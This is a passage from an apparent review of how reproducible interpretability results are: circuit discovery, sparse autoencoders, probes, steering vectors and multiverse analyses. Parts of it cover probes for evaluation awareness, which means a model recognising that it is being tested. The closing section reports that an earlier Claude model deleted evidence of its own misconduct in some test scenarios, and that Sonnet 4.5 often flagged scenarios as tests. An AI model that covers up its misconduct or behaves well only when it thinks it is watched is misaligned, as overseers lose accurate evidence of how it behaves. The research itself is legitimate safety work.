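Wu and colleagues' conclusion about templates needs the same kind of test, because it rests mainly on low overlap. They do report one case where they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another prompt, and it encouraged singular verbs instead. Testing every template's circuit on every other template would show how common such failures are.

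The copying experiment also suggests combining repeated runs by keeping the edges found in most of them, rather than only those found in all. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The majority rule probably works much better because the model has several routes to the answer and ACDC does not always keep the same one.

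### Voting with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use voting to guarantee that small edits to a dataset will not overturn the result. Their method deletes each example at random with probability p, runs any discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, rejects one that is absent from more than τ, and abstains on the others. Leaving out the abstentions gives the final circuit. The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

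r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

An edited example can affect a run only if the run includes it. Each run leaves out an example with probability p = 0.6, so one edit can affect at most 40% of runs, and a component with 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%. Two edits could affect 64% of runs and overturn the majority, so the guarantee covers only one edit (r = 1). The method estimates the votes from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

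Anani and colleagues say their guarantee keeps the method's decision about a component unchanged, but the formula ensures only that the majority vote stays the same. Suppose every run includes a component, and then someone replaces one prompt in the dataset with another that makes the algorithm drop it. If the new prompt appears in 40% of runs, the vote to include the component falls from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would abstain on the edited dataset.

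One edit is also small compared with a bootstrap, which leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average. Anani and colleagues reached r = 59 on larger datasets, but according to the formula, this requires deleting at least 98.8% of the examples in each run. The guarantee covers only changes to the data, so an analyst who replaces EAP-IG with another estimator needs a new certificate.

Removing unstable components also made the circuits smaller. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. Anani and colleagues also report higher accuracy for image classifiers. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. But the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Scores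 so far above the full model's suggest that the circuits do not reproduce the model's behavior.

### What more data cannot settle

More data can reduce sampling noise. Suppose the true averages of edges B and C are 0.101 and 0.099, and each edge's score has a standard deviation across prompts of half its mean. If the scores vary independently, the difference between the averages reaches twice its standard error at about 5,000 prompts. An analyst with enough prompts could determine which edge belongs above the cut-off.

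Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria equally well and cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data. In an OR circuit, for example, keeping either A or B alone reproduces the output perfectly. Méloux and colleagues note that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network reproduced XOR perfectly, and each had several valid readings as a set of logic gates. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A". XOR has only four possible inputs,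 so the ambiguity cannot come from testing only a sample of them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by penalising a second search for reusing edges from the first. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name on every indirect-object prompt with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.04), while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points found circuits that averaged 99.95% accuracy but had only 20 edges in common.

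Chen and colleagues also prove that low-overlap circuits exist under certain assumptions, including that a circuit's total effect is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows very fast with the number of edges, and twenty edges already have more than a million subsets, so many different subsets must have nearly the same total.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the criterion, because a circuit passes this accuracy test whenever the right name scores higher than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also used another search method with two targets. The lowest overlap between runs was 0.06 when the circuit only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's full output distribution. The stricter criterion ruled out some alternative circuits but still left more than one. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra stability to edges that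 help match the whole distribution and may not be needed for the task.

A circuit can also be non-identifiable even when new data reproduces it. By default, ACDC tests the attention heads within each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and kept the threshold fixed, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which only 174 appeared in every run. An analyst who always used the default order could get the same circuit from larger and larger batches and never learn that another order would have produced a different one.

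## Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors built more than once

An analyst has to train or fit sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors to a model's activations before using them, whereas activation patching works directly on the model. Anyone who repeats the work from the beginning therefore produces a new autoencoder, probe or vector as well as a new measurement.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

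h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢeᵢ

Here h is the activation, eᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. At any one time, zᵢ is zero for nearly all features. An encoder calculates zᵢ from h, and a decoder stores the directions eᵢ. Training starts from random weights set by the seed. Probes are the classifiers described earlier, which take activations as input. A steering vector is a direction that an analyst adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

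### How many features return with a new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and used the same 8 billion training tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

Features have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the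 figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About half recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The 75% average is higher than the 42% figure partly because the test required only the decoder directions to match, and partly because the dictionaries were half the size. Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap in larger dictionaries. More training made features more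 stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

In a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, 1.3% of features were unstable, compared with 8% in a middle layer of the much smaller GPT-2, so instability does not always grow with the size of the language model. The low figure for Llama may therefore be partly due to its large dictionary. None of these seed tests used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the most capable models.

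The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so an analyst who checked only reconstruction error would not notice that most of the features differed. Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B.

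### What counts as the same feature

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can make dictionaries much more consistent and should report consistency routinely. Their best SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, which is the average cosine between paired features, not the share of features that match. Four pairs with cosines of 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65 would also average 0.80, but only half would reach 0.7.

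The measure explains at most part of the difference from 42%, since 83% of the pairs in that experiment had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, studied a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Without that tuning, an analyst would probably get a result closer to Paulo and Belrose's.

Rare features were also less consistent than common ones, which the average doesn't show. In the same experiment, the rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 and the most common had 0.96. A feature for something that rarely appears in ordinary text, such as sabotage, would probably be among the less consistent ones.

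Low agreement does not prove that either dictionary is wrong. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. With so much spare room, an SAE can represent one true feature in several reasonable ways, and different runs learn different ones.

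Two SAEs can also have mismatched features because different sets of directions can describe the same space. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can describe any point in the plane as a weighted sum of at most two of its directions. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature in one has a match in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space, though they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. They also found that removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

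Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent across seeds. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, while a standard SAE penalizes feature activity. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent, but the other two seed studies found standard SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 at similar sparsity and found that 0.3% of features were unstable in the standard SAE and 10% in the TopK SAE, though the standard SAE explained less of the variation in the activations (83% against 89%). The three studies differ in layers, settings and scoring, any of which could have reversed the ranking.

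Some apparent consistency between SAEs comes from shared initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Two of those SAEs may therefore agree more than SAEs from independent runs would. Archetypal SAEs were an earlier attempt to stabilise dictionaries, and *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes their gains to shared initialisation.

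Combining runs is a more convincing remedy, though it requires training several SAEs to produce one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features.

### Labels for features

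A feature is a direction that comes without a description. Usually a language model writes a label for it from passages that activate it, and then a model uses the label to predict which other passages activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the label's detection score.

A feature whose label scores well may not reappear when the SAE is trained again. Paulo and Belrose found a feature with a label about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, much as Méloux and colleagues had tested probes on a random BERT. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, but many labels still had high detection scores.

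When two features match, their labels usually agree. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of paired features' labels from 1 to 10. Feature pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. This comparison does not isolate the variance of labelling, which would require labelling the same feature repeatedly with different models or passages.

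The scores are also noisy, because Gerasimov and colleagues tested each label on only 14 passages. If a label is right 80% of the time, its score on 14 independent passages has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the same label could easily score 70% in one test and 90% in another.

### Two accurate probes, two directions

Suppose a probe has to classify statements as true or false from two activation values. In the training data, every true statement gives (1, 1) and every false one gives (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first value has the direction (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has the direction (0, 1). Both probes classify every training statement correctly, even though their directions are perpendicular.

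Suppose the model uses only the first number when it answers, so only changes to the first number affect the answer. The second number records formal wording, which happened to go with truth in this dataset. A true statement in casual language gives (1, −1), so the second probe classifies it as false. Accuracy on the original data could not have revealed either problem.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found directions almost this far apart in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and fitted three kinds of probe to predict which it would follow.

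| Probe | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' mean activations | 0.81 | 14 |
| The same difference, corrected for the spread of the activations | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |

The average cosine between the corrected and uncorrected differences was 0.02, barely higher than for two random directions. The highest average for any pair was 0.30. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the probes as equally accurate, but the table does not support that. A classifier given only the type of instruction and the style of the prompts reached 0.80, so the plain difference of means added almost nothing.

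Regularisation, which keeps a probe from fitting noise, can also rotate its direction. The corrected difference is

w = (Σ + εI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means, Σ measures the spread within groups, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets the strength of the regularisation. Suppose the means differ by (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, with no correlation. With ε near zero, w is (1, 10), which points mostly along the second number. With a very large ε, w points along (1, 0.1), mostly along the first. The cosine between them is 0.2. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used one very small value of ε for this probe, so their experiment does not show how much the choice matters in a real model.

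### Wording, layer and token position

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average activation on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Two published studies reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models score higher.

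Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, always around the same task text. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Resampling only the tasks would therefore have made the probe look almost perfectly reproducible.

The wording also determined whether the score rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another that differed only in the ordinary-use prompt. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Both published results fall within this range.

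Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël then wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. These unstated choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other source. The percentages come from one small family of models and from wordings that Noël designed. They changed in two other families, though the model's share stayed small. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine or ten wordings instead of one.

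Researchers often report the layer where a probe works best, but this can also be unstable. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Several layers performed almost equally well, so a small change in the data was enough to make a different layer the best.

Token position mattered less in these experiments. Using only the last token instead of an average over the prompt lowered the cosine between wordings from 0.37 to 0.35. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) likewise found that probe directions at attention heads were highly stable from one token to the next in arithmetic problems. Directions found by direct optimisation were less stable.

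### Steering with a direction that detects well

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used their directions to steer Llama towards obeying the system prompt. Without steering, Llama obeyed it in 13% of coherent responses to four kinds of conflict. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, raised this to 53%. The corrected difference of means, which separated the two outcomes best, raised it to only 16%. Including incoherent responses could have been misleading, because in one setting 98% of the outputs were repetitive loops.

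*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the same mismatch when it compared a family of directions for several concepts in three models. The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in all six main comparisons and in 59 of 60 comparisons across layers. Probes kept most of their accuracy when carried from one model to another, but steering vectors lost more of their effect in most pairs. The mapping between models may have caused part of that loss.

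Removing a direction found by a statistically significant probe may not change a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model giving up its answer. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, even though the first probe had passed a significance test. Removing one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold for probe scores, but they show that a direction can carry information the model doesn't use.

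Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well on average. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where individual training examples gave similar directions. Earlier work that Braun reviews found that steering can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts even when the average effect is positive.

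### Which safety claims suffer

Implementation variance most weakens claims that name a mechanism. If a developer says that a particular SAE feature is how the model represents deception, a second team may train another SAE and find no such feature. If the evidence is a probe, another probe may be just as accurate but have a different direction. Both kinds of claim need an intervention to show that the model uses the direction, and a repeat with new seeds or wordings to show that it is not specific to one run.

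Failing to find a feature with one SAE can also be weak evidence that the model lacks it. This matters for the hope, mentioned by Paulo and Belrose, that a complete list of features could help verify that a model will never lie. If a deception feature turns up in only 30% of runs, a single SAE will miss it 70% of the time, while ten independent SAEs would all miss it about 3% of the time.

A claim that a probe detects a behaviour may still hold when a rebuilt probe points in a different direction, because the claim depends on the error rate. Two probes at right angles can both be good detectors if both catch the behaviour in realistic new cases. In those cases, the format of the prompt must not be accidentally linked to the behaviour. In the test set that Noël studied, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a probe could do well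 on that set without detecting any awareness of being tested. The same results undermine claims that one model is more aware than another, because the ranking changes with the wording.

### Individual neurons

In 2026, several groups returned to studying the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks, which don't have to be trained separately. Many researchers had turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this problem was largely misdiagnosed and that analysts can study most neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do.

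Two teams studying the same model's neurons don't have to worry about the dictionary seed, but their labels can still differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on what activates the neuron did not mention John, although a label based on what the neuron adds to the output would include it.

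Analysts also have to decide how many neurons to keep. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 active-expert neurons per layer for each token in a 35-billion-parameter model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Whether larger models look simpler therefore depends on whether analysts measure the share of neurons or the number.

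*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

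## Studies that vary many analytic choices at once

Noël's 12 versions of one probe analysis were a small multiverse analysis. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists every defensible option for each setting, runs all the combinations, called specifications, and reports how often the conclusion holds.

Changing one setting at a time can miss disagreements that appear only when several settings change together. Suppose an analyst uses zero ablation, measures probability, and concludes that a behaviour depends mainly on a model's early layers. Changing only the ablation method to mean ablation, or only the metric to logit difference, gives the same answer, so the conclusion looks robust. The analyst would have to test the fourth combination, mean ablation with logit difference, to find that it points to the late layers instead.

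Another approach is to give the same data to several teams and let each analyse them in its usual way. According to *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, this captures the natural variation between researchers. A multiverse analysis instead counts every specification equally, including combinations that few people would choose. It also assumes every specification is correct, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out. The share of specifications that give conflicting results is therefore not the probability that two real analysts would disagree.

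### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

The best-known example of the many-team approach comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams each used a different workflow to analyse scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested nine hypotheses about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task.

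| Hypotheses | Teams that reported an effect | Pairs of teams that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.3% | 27% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% | 34% to 47% |
| Three | 5.7% | 11% |

The last column can be calculated from the shares in the middle column. For the first hypothesis, 59 teams reported an effect and 11 did not, so 59 × 11 = 649 of the 2,415 possible pairs of teams disagreed.

Each team calculated how strongly every point in the brain responded, then applied a cut-off to decide which points were active. The teams agreed more before they applied the cut-off. Maps from the largest group of similar teams had average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis, but after the cut-off the median overlap between two teams' active points was at most 0.06. *Go Figure* argues that researchers usually cite the study as evidence of disagreement and overlook how well the original maps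 agreed. However, the yes-or-no answers still varied about as much when the organisers applied one cut-off and one definition of each region to every team's map. As with circuits, small differences in the scores were enough to change the conclusion.

The majority's conclusions were sometimes unreliable too. The combined maps from all the teams supported four of the nine hypotheses, including three for which most teams had reported no effect. Mistakes also caused some of the disagreement. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps showing the opposite pattern to the majority's, and four of those teams had failed to separate the brain's response to gains from its response to the task as a whole.

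The choice of software may also have affected the results, since the odds of reporting an effect were 6.69 times as high for teams that used the FSL package as for teams that used SPM. If a team using SPM had a 20% chance of reporting an effect, a team using FSL would have a 63% chance. But a second statistical check did not consistently support this difference, and the teams chose their own software, so other habits of the teams that chose each package could explain it.

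Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2019), in *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results*, tested the effect of software more directly. They repeated the analyses of three published studies in the software packages SPM and AFNI, and two of the three in FSL as well, matching the settings as closely as they could. Their *Erratum* (2020) reported errors in five of the 14 analyses. In the corrected results, correlations between maps from different packages ranged from 0.43 to 0.87. After the cut-off, the overlap between two packages' active regions, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0 to about 0.62. The zero came from a study in which only AFNI found any significant decreases in activity.

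Correcting two FSL analyses, which had compared the wrong parts of a task, raised the highest correlation from 0.75 to 0.87, so the researchers' own mistake had caused part of the apparent software effect. Correcting an AFNI analysis lowered its correlation with SPM from 0.75 to 0.65. Bowring and colleagues' main conclusion, that weak effects may not hold across packages, did not change after the corrections.

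Analysts in other fields disagree too, but they seldom reach opposite conclusions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each of 100 studies. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the studies, every reanalyst supported the original claim.

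### One circuit, 15,840 specifications

In August 2026, Mahale reported a multiverse analysis of GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect-object identification. Mahale pre-registered a plan covering seven settings and drafted an abstract for either outcome.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score the edges | 7 |
| Method of removing a component | 7 |
| Kind of altered prompt | 4, for five of the removal methods |
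| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for choosing the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Five removal methods with four kinds of altered prompt make 20 combinations. The other two methods use no altered prompt, so the total is 22. Multiplying by the number of options for each remaining setting gives 22 × 7 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840.

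Over half of those, 8,279, produced no circuit that met the threshold. The losses were very uneven across metrics:

| Metric | Specifications discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (effect of removing the circuit) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence (difference between output distributions) | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (performance of the circuit alone) | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the 7,561 surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. Mahale saw this imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before fixing the plan, but the overall results still give comprehensiveness about twice its intended weight.

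### The flip rate

A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statement gives which layers contain most of the circuit (early, middle or late) and how many components it has (sparse, moderate or distributed). The table shows how often each of the nine possible statements occurred.

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
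|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common statement, "early and distributed", covers 41.1% of specifications. The next most common, "late and sparse", places the same behaviour at the other end of the model.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different statements:

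F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all statements. Suppose ten specifications give "early" six times, "late" three times and "middle" once. They form 45 pairs. Fifteen pairs agree on "early" and three agree on "late", so 27 disagree and the flip rate is 27/45, or 60%. The formula gives the same answer, 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.6.

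The flip rate for Mahale's 7,561 specifications was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if nine statements had been equally common. When Mahale reduced the result to a statement with two possible values, the flip rate was 39.5%, which is within the range for pairs of brain-imaging teams answering yes or no.

Adding specifications can lower the flip rate, because the new ones may agree with the majority. If ten more specifications in the example above all gave "early", the rate would fall from 60% to 35%. So the measured rate isn't necessarily a lower bound for the field, although Mahale calls it one because the library lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation.

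### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The two most common statements differ in size and location, and size explains much of the disagreement. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Comparing only circuits with the same number of edges lowers the flip rate sharply.

| Pairs compared | Statement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | Location and size | 73.2% |
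| All | Location only | 57.3% |
| Same number of edges | Location and size | 27.5% |
| Same number of edges | Location only | 27.1% |

The 73.2% applies when analysts each let their own settings determine the circuit's size, and the 27% when their circuits happen to be the same size.

However, the 27% also averages over two different groups. When circuits were compared with others of their own size, the flip rate was zero for the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges and between 34% and 58% at every smaller size. Without the two largest sizes, the average is about 45%. The smaller circuits matter more here because a circuit that keeps 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model, doesn't narrow down the location much.

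Size also distorts the comparison between discovered circuits and random sets of edges. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for the random sets, so the search found something about the model even though its results varied. Over all sizes, the random sets had the lower flip rate, 67.7% against 73.2%, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's components and therefore always produces the same statement.

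The overlap between circuits needs the same caution. The median pair had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but about 18% of all pairs compared a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. Such a pair can't score above 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one.

### Which settings mattered

Mahale also calculated the flip rate among specifications that shared one setting. Sharing the metric lowered the rate the most, from 73.2% to 59.4%. Sharing any other setting lowered it by at most about three percentage points.

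Metrics may disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give different results in a model with backup components. But readers of a statement such as "mainly in the early layers" can't tell what was measured, because the metric isn't named.

Sharing the seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points. A new batch of prompts can still change individual edges, as happened in the bootstrap experiments on GPT-2 small, without changing which layers contain most of the circuit. An analyst who repeated the search and varied only the seed would therefore see little of the disagreement that Mahale found.

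### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Differences between circuits would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues reached roughly that conclusion for their copying task, where edges found with rare words also helped with common ones. But Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts, and concluded that the circuits were "functionally uncorrelated".

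| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Main task | Indirect-object identification | Copying a word from the prompt |
| What varied | Seven settings | Word frequency and batch of prompts |
| Search method | Gradient estimates | Mainly ACDC |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 88% to 96% on average above 70M |
| Prompts on which two circuits were both right or both wrong | 60% | 78% to 93% above 70M |

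The agreement figures in the last row are hard to interpret alone, because two accurate circuits will agree on most prompts whatever their mechanisms. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows how kappa varies for two equally accurate circuits tested on 100 prompts.

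| Accuracy | Shared mistakes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 of 50 | 52% | 50% | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0 of 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 95% | 1 of 5 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 5 of 5 | 100% | 90.5% | 1 |

At 95% accuracy, kappa depends entirely on a few mistakes. A value near zero means the circuits fail on different prompts, but both give the right answer on at least 90 of the 100 prompts. At 50% accuracy, a value near zero is what two series of coin tosses would give. If the test is only which of two names scores higher, a circuit that is right half the time isn't doing the task, so its disagreement with another such circuit is not evidence of two mechanisms.

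Mahale's kappa was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and these were right only about half the time. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so two of them could do the task in the same way and still have a low kappa if their occasional mistakes differed. Neither group shows that two good circuits use different mechanisms.

The low kappa may also have another cause. Mahale does not specify whether all the circuits ran on the same prompts. If the prompts differed between seeds and the calculation paired them by position, kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits. Scoring every circuit on one common set of prompts would rule this out.

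Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits may not make the same mistakes either. If their mistakes were unrelated, circuits with average accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, almost exactly the observed range. The evidence that the circuits are interchangeable therefore has to come from the transfer tests rather than the agreement rates.

Differences in circuit quality probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, a gradient method from the same family as Mahale's searches. In models above 70M parameters, its circuits were right on only 2% to 15% of prompts when they had as many edges as the ACDC circuits. They needed two to five times as many edges to recover about half of the model's accuracy. Méloux and colleagues argue that sensitivity to analytic choices comes from non-identifiability. That may be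 right for the ACDC circuits, but small circuits found with gradients may disagree simply because they fit badly.

The studies also differ in what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input and kept the method fixed, whereas most of Mahale's settings belong to the method. ACDC had found the group's circuits using replacement values from altered prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested these circuits with mean ablation instead, accuracy fell to between 14% and 68%, and with zero ablation it was close to chance for the circuits in the larger models. So the circuits were largely interchangeable across inputs, but they did not keep working when the ablation method changed.

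A fairer test of Mahale's conclusion would use only circuits of similar size that do the task well, and measure whether each still works under the others' settings. Neither study did this. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models Bayat Makou and colleagues used, with 924 searches and three seeds instead of five. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The replication uses the same indirect-object task, so it could show whether the disagreement extends to a second model, but not whether it extends to copying.

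## How safety cases, system cards and regulation use interpretability evidence

Mahale's circuit statements only imitated a regulatory filing, but developers already publish interpretability results about real models in system cards, their technical reports on how they built and tested a model. Several of Anthropic's cards include such results, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives enough detail to follow one result from experiment to conclusion.

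### Did Claude behave well because it recognised the test?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented workplace scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It reports that Sonnet 4.5 never did so, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did in about 11% of scenarios. But in more than 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well because it recognised the tests, the results would be poor evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

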